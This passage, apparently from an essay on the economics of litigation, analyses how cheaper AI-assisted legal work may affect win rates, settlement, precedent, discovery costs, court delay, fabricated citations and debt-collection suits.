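Klerman and Lee report that most studies of real cases find win rates other than 50%. This is not a decisive test of Priest and Klein's theory, under which win rates approach 50% only as litigants become very accurate in predicting outcomes. Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, tested the theory more carefully by comparing kinds of case and judges with different trial rates. Plaintiffs won about half of trials where few cases went to trial,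 but their win rate was often far from half where many did. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, found that the model fitted four of six types of case. Chang and Hubbard, who applied the theory to foreign court data in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, call the earlier support for it qualified.

Priest and Klein's more basic claim, that tried cases differ from settled ones, has held up better. In thirteenth-century England, victims of crime could prosecute privately and settle with the accused, until judges began to ignore the settlements and send those cases to juries anyway. Klerman compared verdicts in cases that the parties had and had not settled, and found that juries convicted more than twice as often in one group as in the other. In a study of New York contingency-fee cases, however, Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) found that the average settlement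 almost equaled the average value of going to trial, which suggests little or no selection.

Priest and Klein also concluded that we can learn nothing about the law or the quality of claims from win rates, because the selection of cases for trial would always return the rates to the same level. They assumed that 99% of American cases settle, since only about 1% reached trial. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at about two-thirds, because judges end many cases without a trial, for example by granting summary judgment. They showed in 2014 that a change in the law or in the strength of claims should therefore usually change the win rate.

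In the example with informed defendants, if every defendant's chance of losing fell by 10 percentage points, to a range of 10% to 70%, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial would fall from 35% to 25%. But if the cost of a trial also fell from $15,000 to $4,000 a side, the win rate would be 36%, almost the same as before. AI may be lowering both the average strength of claims and the cost of trials, so an unchanged win rate doesn't prove that claims are as strong as they used to be.

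Siegelman and Donohue (1995) found that people bring more employment discrimination cases in recessions. Someone who stays unemployed for longer can claim more lost pay, so a smaller chance of winning is enough to make suing worthwhile. Lowering the cost of suing has the same effect. *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate* (Lahav and Siegelman 2019) reports that the additional cases were more likely than others to settle and that the plaintiffs' win rate fell only slightly. If AI brings in weaker claims in the same way, verdicts may reflect only a small part of the change.

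In Eisenberg and Farber's *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, the cost of a lawsuit varies more among individuals than among corporations. The people who sue tend to be those with low costs, who are also less afraid of a trial. Using data on more than 200,000 federal civil cases, the paper finds that such differences help to predict both trial rates and win rates. Chatbots add many more people to this low-cost group.

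### The long fall in trials and plaintiff victories

A theory of selection should explain two large changes in American federal courts, one of which is the near disappearance of trials. The table's figures come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* (2025), except those for 2022, which come from the 2024 edition.

| Year | Civil cases closed | Cases that reached trial | Share |
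|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 213,429 | 9,263 | 4.3% |
| 2005 | 270,973 | 3,899 | 1.4% |
| 2015 | 274,362 | 2,968 | 1.1% |
| 2022 | 307,923 | 2,121 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 407,379 | 1,681 | 0.4% |

The number of trials is a better guide than the share of cases that go to trial, because the end of one mass litigation can close tens of thousands of cases at once. The number of trials fell by 82% between 1990 and 2025. Thompson predicted that AI would make trials more common, but no such effect is visible in these figures. It is still early to look for one, since a case filed in 2024 may not reach trial for years.

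Judges can decide as many cases as before even when fewer go to trial. George and Yoon (2022), in *The Visible Trial*, found that federal trials fell steadily between 1980 and 2019, but they argue that judges still resolve disputes through other rulings and through their assessments of each side's case. Lahav and Siegelman cite Gillian Hadfield, who corrected errors in the federal records and concluded that other rulings, not settlements, had replaced trials. A motion for summary judgment is mostly research and writing, which AI makes much cheaper, so more cases may end in a written ruling even if no more go to trial.

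Plaintiffs also win less often than they used to. They won almost 70% of the cases that federal judges and juries decided in 1985 and about 30% by 1995, according to Lahav and Siegelman. These figures cover every decision that ended a case, including rulings without a trial. The win rate has fluctuated since then but has not recovered. If it had stayed at its peak, plaintiffs would have won about 570,000 more cases by mid-2017.

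About 60% of the fall in plaintiffs' win rate came from a change in the kinds of case. In 1985 the federal government brought more than 46,000 suits to recover overpaid veterans' benefits and won almost all of them. These suits made up over a quarter of all decided cases. By 1994 there were only 634, a drop that would have lowered the average win rate even if other plaintiffs had done no worse. A wave of suits by people without lawyers, who tend to lose more often, could lower the overall win rate in the same way, without judges treating any kind of case differently.

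The remaining 40% of the fall, about 14 points, is harder to explain. Of the 28 largest kinds of case, 25 had a lower win rate in 2016 than in 1985, including copyright, medical malpractice and insurance, which have little in common. Lahav and Siegelman doubt that the cause was people filing weaker claims. Weak claims might have settled before a ruling. Lawyers who kept losing would have become choosier, and it is hard to see why that would take ten years. Total filings were also falling, so plaintiffs would have had to bring fewer good cases while bringing more bad ones.

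That last argument would not apply when filings rise because suing has become cheaper. The number of weak claims could then grow while the number of good ones stayed the same.

*Can the Priest-Klein Model Explain the Falling Plaintiff Win Rate?* (Lindquist, 2019), an undergraduate thesis, tested two other explanations. Cases in multidistrict litigation had lower win rates and higher settlement rates, as Priest and Klein's model would predict, and judges' politics also affected results, but neither accounted for much of the decline. Even with decades of federal data, researchers cannot explain why plaintiffs began to lose more often, which is a reason for caution about explaining any change in win rates over the few years since chatbots appeared.

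### Precedent and the evolution of law

Litigants usually ignore the value of a precedent to people outside the case, so Shavell thinks there may be too many settlements as well as too few suits. Suppose two sides settle to avoid spending $30,000 on a trial, but a ruling would have saved 1,000 other people $100 each on legal advice. The settlement saves the parties $30,000 but costs those 1,000 people $100,000 in total.

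However, a jury's verdict on how fast someone was driving sets no precedent. Precedents come from judges' rulings on legal questions, mostly on appeal, and a judge can often answer such a question before trial. The benefit of a precedent is also greatest for the first case to raise a question. The hundredth suit over the same contract term costs as much as the first but adds very little to the law.

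An older argument holds that litigation improves the law even if judges don't try to. Priest and Paul Rubin each published a version in 1977. A legal rule is inefficient if it makes one party bear the cost of preventing accidents when someone else could prevent them more cheaply. Inefficient rules impose larger costs than efficient ones, so the people who bear those costs have more to gain from challenging the rules in court. Inefficient rules therefore come before judges more often and are more likely to change.

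Suppose the law makes truckers responsible for accidents at loading docks. Truckers have to spend $50,000 to prevent these accidents, but warehouses could prevent them for $10,000. Challenging the rule costs $15,000, and judges decide at random. An even chance of saving $50,000 is worth $25,000 to the truckers, so they sue. They eventually win, and the warehouses become responsible. An even chance of saving $10,000 is worth only $5,000 to the warehouses, so they don't sue, and the better rule stays.

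Thompson applies this argument to AI and expects tort law to improve faster, because people will be able to challenge bad rules that were once too expensive to fight. In contract and property law, he thinks cheaper drafting will let people cover more possibilities in their contracts, leaving less for courts to decide, but cheaper litigation will give them less reason to write detailed contracts. He expects contracts to become more detailed in commercial real estate and large infrastructure projects, and less detailed in commodity trading and mass consumer goods.

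The loading-dock example shows that cheaper litigation does not always help. If a challenge costs $40,000, nobody sues and the bad rule stays, so a cut to $15,000 improves the law, as Thompson predicts. But if AI cuts the cost to $4,000, the warehouses sue as well, the rule goes back and forth, and the worse version is in force about half the time. The high cost of suing had protected the good rule. In practice, costs and stakes vary, so this protection would weaken without disappearing, and judges do better than chance. Still, the argument that cheaper litigation improves the law depends on bad rules drawing more challenges than good ones, not on the total number of challenges.

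Thompson concludes that frivolous suits would not undermine the result, because the people who bring them always settle or drop them before trial. In Katz's model, however, weak claims lead to more trials of genuine claims, and those trials need not raise any question about the law.

A more serious objection is that most plaintiffs have no stake in the rule. The truckers sue because the rule will affect them for years, but a driver hurt in one accident wants her damages and has little reason to spend more on changing the law for later victims. Even if a chatbot halves her legal costs, she has no reason to turn down a good settlement to set a precedent.

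Her opponent may care a great deal about the rule. Suppose her $100,000 claim raises a recurring legal question, and losing would cost the driver's insurer another $300,000 in later cases. If the insurer thinks she has an even chance of winning, it will pay up to $215,000 to settle when its trial costs are $15,000, and up to $204,000 when they are $4,000. She would accept far less than either amount, so the case settles and no judge decides the question.

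## Costs imposed on opponents and courts

An insurer that would pay $215,000 to keep a judge from ruling on a $100,000 claim would also spend heavily on lawyers if the claim went to court, giving the driver's lawyer more to answer. A model with a fixed cost for each side, *a* or *b*, leaves this out. In practice, each side decides how much to spend partly in response to the other, so cheaper legal work can lead both to buy more of it without making the lawsuit any cheaper.

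### Why a lower price can leave the bill unchanged

Suppose $100,000 is at stake, an hour of legal work costs $250, and the plaintiff's chance of winning equals her share of all the hours the two sides buy. Economists call this a Tullock contest. Once each side has bought 100 hours, one more hour would raise her chance by about a quarter of a percentage point. That is worth about $250 to her, the price of the hour, so neither she nor the defendant has a reason to buy more. Each side spends $25,000 and has an even chance of winning.

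If AI cuts the price of an hour's worth of work from $250 to $50, each side has reason to buy more, until both have 500 hours instead of 100 and another hour would be worth only its price. Each side still spends $25,000 and the plaintiff's chance of winning is still 50%, but the court receives five times as much paper.

| Price of an hour's worth of work (plaintiff, defendant) | Hours (plaintiff, defendant) | Each side spends | Plaintiff's chance |
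|---|---|---|---|
| $250, $250 | 100, 100 | $25,000 | 50% |
| $50, $50 | 500, 500 | $25,000 | 50% |
| $1,250, $250 | 11, 56 | $13,900 | 17% |
| $50, $250 | 278, 56 | $13,900 | 83% |

In this model, a plaintiff who drafts her own papers might need $1,250 worth of effort to match an hour of a lawyer's work, while the defendant's lawyer charges $250 an hour. She can't do much at that cost, so she has a 17% chance of winning and the defendant spends $13,900. If a chatbot lowers her cost to $250, her chance rises to 50% and the defendant spends $25,000, although his lawyer's rate hasn't changed. If her cost falls to $50, he is at a disadvantage and both sides spend less. Lawsuits cost the most when the two sides are evenly matched.

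Cheaper legal work can also lead both sides to hire lawyers for a dispute they would otherwise have left to the judge. Suppose a judge looks into a $10,000 dispute herself, and her findings count for as much as ten hours of legal work on each side. At $250 an hour, neither side gains by hiring a lawyer. At $50 an hour, each side buys 40 hours. Together they spend $4,000 on a dispute that previously involved no legal fees, and each still has an even chance of winning.

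Spending in such a contest can be wasteful even when the merits affect who wins. If the facts favor the plaintiff enough that one of her hours counts for as much as three of the defendant's, she wins 75% of the time and each side spends $18,750. She would still win 75% of the time if both sides spent a tenth as much, but a side that cut back alone would reduce its chance of winning.

A limit on the amount of work changes the result. If the judge in the $100,000 case limited each side to 100 hours' worth of filings, the fall in price would cut each side's bill from $25,000 to $5,000.

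### The private and the social motive to spend

Shavell's 1997 article traces the mismatch between private and social motives to sue to two externalities, and applies similar reasoning to spending on litigation. A litigant spends another dollar on her case if it raises what she expects to win, or lowers what she expects to lose, by more than a dollar. Society gains from that dollar only if it leads people to behave better, usually because courts reach more accurate results.

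Much litigation spending is not worth its cost to society because it cancels out, as when each side hires an expert and the two are equally convincing. Some of it does harm, since a careless driver with a very good lawyer may persuade a jury that he was careful, which gives other careless drivers less to fear. Even honest and useful evidence may cost more than it is worth to society. A plaintiff will pay $5,000 for a report that proves her loss was $20,000 larger than it looked, but the report, like a trial over the size of a loss, doesn't make anyone drive more carefully.

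The private incentive to sue can also be too weak. Someone with a $3,000 claim over a faulty heater won't pay $5,000 to have its valve tested, even though the result might lead the manufacturer to fix thousands of heaters. If AI cut the cost of such evidence to $1,000, she might buy it, and society would gain. So the effect of cheaper legal work depends on what people buy with the savings. Society benefits from facts that a court would otherwise lack, but gains very little from a longer argument that draws a longer reply.

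### Will AI lower legal bills?

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that clients should not expect AI to lower the cost of getting what they want from the law. They say AI makes the outputs of legal work, such as motions and contracts, cheaper, but clients care about outcomes, such as a settled dispute. The outcome of a dispute often depends on whether a lawyer's work is better than the other side's, so both sides may produce more, and lawyers who bill by the hour have no reason to resist.

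They name two other obstacles: laws against practicing law without a license, which may keep AI services off the market, and the limited speed at which human judges and clients can read.

The argument also covers spending that does not improve a party's case. A party that can raise its opponent's costs shifts the settlement range in its own favor, so it can get a better settlement without a stronger case.

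Curl and colleagues accept that the extra work may make results more accurate, but they doubt that the gain always exceeds the cost, especially once judges have too much to read. They also concede that an arms race may stop because some legal questions are only so complicated and many courts limit the length of filings, as in the example with a 100-hour cap.

Their argument is weakest for people who have no lawyer now. A tenant who faces her landlord's lawyer alone can barely contest the case, so she is not in an arms race. If AI helps both sides, she gains more from her first competent document than the landlord gains from his fiftieth. The dispute may cost more, as it does in the table when the plaintiff's price falls from $1,250 to $250, but she now has a real chance of winning. Work without an opponent, such as drafting a will, should also get cheaper, as they acknowledge.

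AI could also save firms money outside legal work. In a 2017 study of customers of the legal-software company Clio, lawyers spent 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work and collected payment for 1.6 hours. Much of the rest of the day went to administration and finding clients. An AI that took over those tasks could make small firms cheaper without increasing the paperwork sent to opponents.

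Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, also expects legal work to grow, but because lower prices will bring in clients who could not afford lawyers before. The paradox is named for the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient use of a resource could raise total consumption of it. Total legal work grows under both accounts, so growth alone doesn't show which is right. Growth that comes from new people getting help makes each of them better off, whereas growth that comes from the same litigants sending each other more documents may leave them all worse off.

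### Electronic discovery

The spread of email and digital files is the best historical test of whether technology makes discovery cheaper. People began to write down and keep far more than they had on paper, so discovery did not necessarily become cheaper, even though searching a computer is faster than searching a filing cabinet.

The side that holds the documents normally pays to find them, read them and remove any that are privileged, such as confidential messages with its lawyers. A request for every email about a product takes a few minutes to write, but answering it may require searching servers, laptops and backups in several offices, then having a lawyer read the results. *Allocating the Costs of Discovery*, from IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, cites a case in which the estimated cost of checking for privileged documents was between $16.5 million and $70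 million.

The burden of discovery is most one-sided when an employee or customer sues a large company, because the company has nearly all the data and can't retaliate with a request of similar size. Two companies can each burden the other with large requests. Curl and colleagues note that Judge Frank Easterbrook compared discovery to nuclear war, and they describe a lawyer who produced documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them hard to read.

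RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras, examined what eight very large companies spent on electronic discovery. Each company chose at least five cases, and 57 cases in all had usable figures. At the median, 73% of the cost of producing documents went to reviewing them, 19% to processing the files and 8% to collecting them. Outside law firms received about 70% of the money. Pace and Zakaras warn that neither the companies nor the cases are representative, so the figures show how large defendants divide their spending but can't be used to estimate what a typical defendant spends.

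Even the most optimistic estimates put a human reviewer's speed at about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each, which is enough to skim a page and a half. Reviewers also disagreed about which documents were relevant. In one study, seven teams of lawyers received the same instructions and the same 28,000 documents, sorted by topic into 12,000 groups, and judged whether each group was relevant. One team judged 23% of the groups relevant, and another judged 54% relevant.

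Ordinary federal cases look very different. Lee and Willging (2009), in *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, questioned lawyers in a national sample of cases that closed in the last quarter of 2008. About 47% replied, and 2,371 of them reported at least one kind of discovery. The table compares their answers with those from a similar 1997 survey, with the 1997 dollar amounts converted to 2008 prices.

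| | Plaintiffs, 1997 | Plaintiffs, 2009 | Defendants, 1997 | Defendants, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of the case | $13,363 | $15,000 | $20,043 | $20,000 |
| Cost at the 95th percentile | $267,250 | $280,000 | $200,438 | $300,000 |
| Median share spent on discovery | 50% | 20% | 50% | 27% |

As business moved from paper to email, the cost of defending a typical federal case hardly changed, but the cost of defending the most expensive cases rose by half. This fits the idea that stored data mainly burdened defendants who had a lot of it, though Lee and Willging caution that two surveys do not establish a trend. In 2009, discovery cost the median plaintiff 1.6% of the amount at stake and the median defendant 3.3%. Even where a party had requested electronic data, electronic discovery made up only 5% of the plaintiff's discovery costs and 10% of the defendant's at the median.

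Other figures are much higher because they come from different kinds of cases. Hubbard's *Preservation Costs Survey* (2014) compares a median of $20,000 from the 2009 survey with an IAALS figure of $3.5 million for discovery in a "midsize" case. The gap in discovery costs is even larger, because the $20,000 covers the whole case. Curl and colleagues cite a survey in which Fortune 200 companies' average spending on large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, or by about 40% after inflation. Business and defense-lawyer groups ran that survey, and a company's total also rises if more people sue it.

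The Federal Judicial Center's 2010 analysis of the 2009 survey answers compared cases with similar stakes, length and complexity. Plaintiffs who requested electronic data but supplied none spent about 37% more than plaintiffs in cases without electronic discovery. Defendants who only supplied data did not spend significantly more, while those who both supplied and requested it spent about 17% more. Each dispute over electronic data added about 10% to either side's costs. These estimates probably understate the cost of electronic discovery, since it can make a case longer and more complex, and the analysis held both constant.

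The survey also allows a rough check on the contest model, which predicts that each side spends a quarter of the stakes, so doubling the stakes doubles spending. In the survey, median costs were only about a tenth of median stakes, and doubling the stakes raised costs by about 19%. Most cases settle before the two sides have spent what a fight to the end would cost. More than 60% of the lawyers surveyed also said the two sides had cooperated in ways that made discovery cheaper. The kind of arms race that Curl and colleagues describe seems to occur in some lawsuits but not most.

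### Do discovery costs force settlements?

Defendants often say that discovery is so expensive that they have to settle cases they would have won. In a survey by the American Bar Association's Section of Litigation, 83% of lawyers agreed that litigation costs force settlements that the merits do not justify.

Lee and Willging instead asked lawyers about one particular case, and got a different answer. About half said the cost of discovery had no effect on the likelihood of settlement. Among plaintiffs' lawyers, 27% said it increased the likelihood to some extent, as did 30% of defendants' lawyers, but only 2% and 2.8%, respectively, said the case would not have settled otherwise. In cases that settled, 36% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 40% of defendants' lawyers reported some effect.

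The two surveys also differ on how much discovery costs. Lawyers in the ABA survey put it at a median of 70% of the cost of cases that do not go to trial, compared with 20% and 27% in the case-based survey. People asked for a general impression may think of their worst cases, so the lower figures deserve more weight for ordinary disputes, although lawyers may not want to admit that they settled a good case to save money. Any future cost widens the settlement range and leads people to settle strong claims as well as weak ones, so a higher likelihood of settlement does not prove injustice.

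In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court relied partly on the defendants' argument that the expense of discovery would push defendants to settle weak cases before a judge could look at the evidence. Customers had accused regional telephone companies of secretly agreeing not to compete, mainly because the companies had stayed out of each other's territory. The Court ruled that a complaint must contain enough facts to make its claim plausible, and upheld the dismissal of this one. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), it confirmed that this standard applies to all federal civil cases.

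J. Douglas Richards, a law-firm partner, says such claims about discovery have no empirical support and conflict with the 2009 survey, particularly its figure of 1.6% of the stakes. His objection to the general rule is fair, but it is weaker against the decision in *Twombly* itself, because a proposed class action on behalf of most of the country's telephone customers is far from the median case. The ruling saves defendants money at the expense of plaintiffs whose proof is in the defendant's files. Those plaintiffs must plead facts before they can use discovery to get them, and a chatbot can improve a complaint's wording but can't supply the missing facts.

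### Proportionality and cheaper review

In December 2015 the federal courts changed the discovery rule to emphasize that requests must be proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the amount at stake, the importance of the issues, who has the information, what each side can afford, and whether the burden exceeds the likely benefit. The *Buyer's Guide* from Decover, which sells document-review software, cites *Henry v. Morgan's Hotel Group* (2016). In that case a New York judge refused to enforce subpoenas because the side seeking the documents had not shown that the requests were proportional.

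This test works as a budget, so a lower price can lead to more discovery instead of a smaller bill. If a judge thinks $50,000 is a reasonable amount to spend on review, that pays for 50,000 documents at $1 each, or 500,000 at ten cents each. Curl and colleagues expect judges to allow more discovery as review gets cheaper. Abramowicz sees a benefit in similar reasoning about trials, because if judges explicitly weighed the cost of a trial when ruling on summary judgment, cheaper legal work would justify letting more cases go to a verdict.

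Predictive coding software, which could lower the price, already existed. Lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or not, and the program learns from the sample to score the rest. Pace and Zakaras cite a study by Equivio, a company that sold such software, which estimated that it would have cut lawyers' review hours by about 80% on one set of documents, not counting the software's own cost. None of the eight companies was using it for review. Their lawyers would have lost income, and no judge had clearly approved the method. A federal magistrate judge in New York did so in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*.

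If review accounts for 73% of the cost of producing a given set of documents, cutting the cost of review by 80% would cut the total by 58%. The saving would disappear if the set then grew to about two and a half times its former size. There is no good measurement of whether the saving or the growth in documents has been larger. Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) put similar questions to lawyers in cases that closed in late 2018, but only 91 answered, too few to support any conclusion about the software or the 2015 rule. Estimates of cost per gigabyte differ by factors of ten to a hundred, according to GW Law's model for projecting discovery costs.

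The evidence on discovery partly supports Curl and colleagues. Digital files did not make lawsuits cheaper, despite faster searching, but there is no sign that they made the typical federal case more expensive.

### Fake citations and longer filings

AI has added a burden that email did not, because a chatbot can invent a court ruling. The person who files it saves the trouble of research, while the opponent and the judge have to look for a case that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, counts court decisions about such inventions. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% from that year. *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (Kaste, 2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by April 2026, with about 800 from American courts.

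Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, found that five cases in a motion did not exist and had to research the rules on lawyers' misuse of AI instead of settling a routine point of procedure. Some opponents recover part of their expenses. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that had found their fake citations. Strom reports that in a suit over internet domain names, the defendant's lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for the time they had spent dealing with fake citations and other abusive filings by a man representing himself. The judge awarded them a little over $66,000, and the man has appealed with a 456-page brief.

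Eight hundred decisions is a small number compared with the 407,379 civil cases that federal courts closed in 2025 alone, but it includes only the fabrications that a judge noticed and wrote about. The work of checking also doesn't depend on how many turn up. If one brief in a hundred contains a fake case, a careful opponent has to check all hundred. This burden should shrink, because the best models now rarely make things up and software can look up a citation in seconds.

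The length of filings may be the more lasting problem. Colbert (2026), in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, describes work at a Minneapolis defense firm in the summer of 2025, when complaints from people without lawyers grew longer and looked more professional but were still legally unsound. The firm had to answer every claim, even those taken from a template, because a defendant who ignores a claim may lose the right to contest it. Motions to dismiss also grew longer, and disputes over discovery multiplied.

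A defense lawyer in Denver told Strom that employment cases against such plaintiffs cost about 10% to 15% more than usual, because the plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over discovery. The median employment case in Hannaford-Agor and Waters' 2012 survey cost $88,000, so this would add roughly $9,000 to $13,000 and widen the gap between private and social value by the same amount. Defense lawyers are not neutral, and a count of docket entries per case would be a better test than their impressions. Still, the estimated increase is far smaller than what a plaintiff saves by doing without a lawyer.

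### The largest firms' bills

According to Zhang and colleagues, the largest American law firms reported 13% more revenue in 2025 on nearly the same number of billable hours, so their clients were clearly not paying less. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on an arms race.

Suppose an hour of work costs a firm $300 to provide. Ten of its clients would pay up to $1,000 an hour, and ten others would leave if the rate went above $700. If each client buys one hour, the firm makes a profit of $8,000 by charging $700 and keeping all 20, or $7,000 by charging $1,000 and keeping ten, so it charges $700. If AI then makes cheaper firms good enough to attract the ten price-sensitive clients, the expensive firm no longer has a reason to hold its rate down, so it charges the remaining clients $1,000 and sells half as many hours.

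The 2025 figures fit this only in part. Demand grew faster at lower-priced firms, but hours at the largest firms stayed flat instead of falling. Rates were also rising before AI could have had much effect. Curl and colleagues report that the median partner's rate at large firms rose by 5.4% in 2023 and 5.1% in 2024, to $1,050 an hour. Large firms also earn money from mergers and other work outside the courts, so their revenue is weak evidence about the cost of lawsuits. Zhang and colleagues find that households' inflation-adjusted spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend even as more people represented themselves. That is closer to what Chang expects than to a collapse in demand for lawyers.

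### Waiting as a price

Judges' time is harder to expand than the services litigants buy. Congress rarely creates federal judgeships, and Bloomberg Law describes a shortage of judges that has already produced backlogs. When demand for judges' time exceeds supply and filing fees don't rise, litigants wait. George Priest argued in *Private Litigants and the Court Congestion Problem* (1989) that this delay discourages lawsuits much as a higher fee would. A longer wait makes a lawsuit worth less, which discourages later suits and encourages settlement, and a shorter wait does the opposite. Attempts to reduce delay therefore tend to attract more cases.

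Suppose a court can hear 1,000 cases a year, and 1,000 people a year have claims with an expected award of at least $10,000. Suing costs $9,000 upfront, and plaintiffs value a dollar a year from now at 90 cents. If the wait for a hearing is one year, a claim with an expected award of $10,000 is worth exactly the $9,000 it costs to bring. If the wait were shorter, more than 1,000 people a year would sue and the queue would grow, while a longer wait would lead fewer people to sue and the queue would shrink.

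Now suppose AI cuts the cost of suing by $1,000, to $8,000. More people sue, and the queue grows until the wait reaches about 2.1 years, at which point a $10,000 award at the end of it is worth only $8,000 today. The court still hears 1,000 cases a year. The person with the $10,000 claim is no better off, because the longer wait cancels her saving. Someone with an expected award of $100,000 is much worse off. She saves $1,000 in legal costs but loses $10,000 to delay, so the value of her suit falls from $81,000 to $72,000.

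The defendant gains most of that $10,000 by keeping his money for another year, so it is not all a loss to society. Society loses because injurers who expect to pay later have less reason to be careful, and because some plaintiffs need the money for treatment or rent. Some courts add interest to the award for the time before judgment, which reduces both effects.

Longer waits for trial can also hurt people who settle. In the earlier settlement example with trial costs of $15,000 a side, the plaintiff would accept $45,000 and the defendant would pay up to $65,000. If the trial is delayed by two more years and both sides discount at the same rate, the range falls to $33,600 to $55,500, and the midpoint drops by about $10,000. Curl and colleagues predict that settlements will worsen in this way. A plaintiff who can't wait will do worse still against an insurance company that can. Defendants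 don't always gain from delay, since a doctor with a good defense may have to live with an accusation for years.

Courts' capacity is less fixed in practice than in this example, because judges can spend less time on each case. Federal courts closed almost 50% more cases in 2025 than in 2015, although mass litigation inflates the figure. State courts under pressure have passed debt cases to assistants or relaxed their standards of evidence, which shortens the queue by lowering the quality of the decisions. Arbel's rough estimate, cited by Curl and colleagues, is that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. He calculates that moving all $2.7 billion of civil legal aid to the federal courts, which cost $9.4 billion, would raise their capacity by at most 30%.

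Delay is also a poor way to screen lawsuits, because it most discourages plaintiffs whose costs are high relative to their expected award. A plaintiff who must spend $8,000 to pursue an expected award of $10,000 gives up once the wait passes 2.1 years. A weak claim with an expected award of $1,000 that costs $200 to bring with a chatbot would still be worth filing if the wait were 15 years.

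## Earlier changes in the cost of claiming

Suing became much cheaper for some people long before AI could draft a complaint. American debt collectors began filing lawsuits by the thousand, lawyers began bringing small claims in bulk under companies' own arbitration clauses, and European websites began handling passengers' claims for late flights. The British government introduced a fee for employment claims in 2013, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2017. These episodes give some idea of how many claims a change in cost adds or removes, and how strong those claims are.

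### Debt collection in American state courts

A bank that gives up on an unpaid credit card bill can sell it. The buyer pays a fraction of the face value, sometimes less than a cent on the dollar, and may try to collect the full amount. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020), the face value of the debts that debt buyers bought rose from $6 billion in 1993 to $98 billion in 2013. A firm with thousands of similar accounts can have one law office file many nearly identical suits in the same court, which lowers the cost of each.

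Over the same twenty years, the number of debt suits in state courts rose from under 1.7 million to about 4 million a year, or from one in nine civil cases to one in four. Cheaper filing was only part of the reason, since American households also owed far more. Total civil filings fell by 18% between 2009 and 2017 even as debt suits rose, so people were bringing fewer suits of other kinds.

The number of debt collection suits has been growing again since the pandemic. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) puts the 2022 total at up to 4.7 million. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that in four states with data for 2025, one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of all debt suits, and its filings were nearly five times the 2019 number. GBH's *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60% in two years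 in Mass. courts* (2026) reports that three debt buyers filed more than half of the consumer debt cases in Massachusetts.

David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told *The New York Times* (*It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court*, 2026) that technology lets debt buyers analyze large batches of accounts and profit from smaller balances. Contract filings, which include debt suits, rose by 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, according to the National Center for State Courts, while other civil filings did not rise in the same way. The center has suggested that AI explains part of the increase. But ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain the 2022 increase. Older software, rising debts and the reopening of the courts are more likely causes.

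More than 70% of debt suits end in a default judgment, because the person being sued doesn't respond. Some people know they owe the money and see no point in turning up. Others don't recognize the name of the company that bought their debt, or never learn of the suit. Consumers took part in fewer than one in ten of the 2.2 million California cases in Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation*.

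Courts usually enter default judgments without finding that the debt is real, that the amount is right or that the plaintiff has sued the right person. They can even enter one on a debt too old to sue over, since the defendant normally has to raise that defense. Nobody knows how many of these judgments are wrong. Pew Charitable Trusts cites a study of 165,000 Utah cases in which defendants with lawyers won 53% of the time and those without won 19%. People with a good defense are more likely to hire a lawyer, so the difference overstates the effect of having one, but it suggests that many undefended claims would fail if someone answered them.

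Debt collectors have little reason to check whether their claims are valid, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a debt buyer pays $150 to bring each suit, 70% of defendants default, and the buyer collects an average of $600 on each default judgment and nothing from the other suits. Each suit then brings in $420 on average, or $270 after costs. If defendants are just as likely to default on invalid claims, those claims are worth as much to the buyer as valid ones. In a batch of 1,000 accounts with 100 wrong ones, checking every account at $10 each would cost $10,000, and dropping the wrong ones would give up another $27,000.

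Debt suits do have social value, because lenders charge less when they expect to collect, and some of what a debt buyer recovers goes back to lenders in the price they get for unpaid accounts. This is a reason to want some debt suits, but not necessarily the extra ones that cheap filing brings in. According to Pew, most household debt in collection follows a shock such as illness, divorce or a lost job. The threat of a suit can do little to prevent these shocks. A judgment against a person who has already paid, or never borrowed, weakens the incentive to repay, because it treats her the same as someone who defaulted.

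Being sued costs people more than their legal bills. In one Maryland study, fees, court costs and interest added $512 to an average debt of $2,811. Collectors emptied more than 7,500 of 13,000 bank accounts they garnished in Missouri in 2012.

California tried to raise the cost of claiming again with a law that took effect in 2014 and required debt buyers to produce better evidence. Debt Collection Lab found that default judgments fell and that judgments took ten weeks longer to obtain, at least for a few years. The effect may have faded because courts stopped looking closely at the evidence. Research in California, Connecticut and Minnesota, summarized by Pew Charitable Trusts, suggests that officials there may not thoroughly check the documents they require.

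### Mass arbitration

Many consumer and employment contracts require disputes to go to an arbitrator, a private judge, and forbid customers or workers to bring class actions. That ban made small claims unattractive, since few people will pay a lawyer to recover $200. To keep arbitration affordable for individuals, the main providers charge the business most of the fees. According to the National Law Review, the business can owe a couple of thousand dollars per case before an arbitrator considers the merits.

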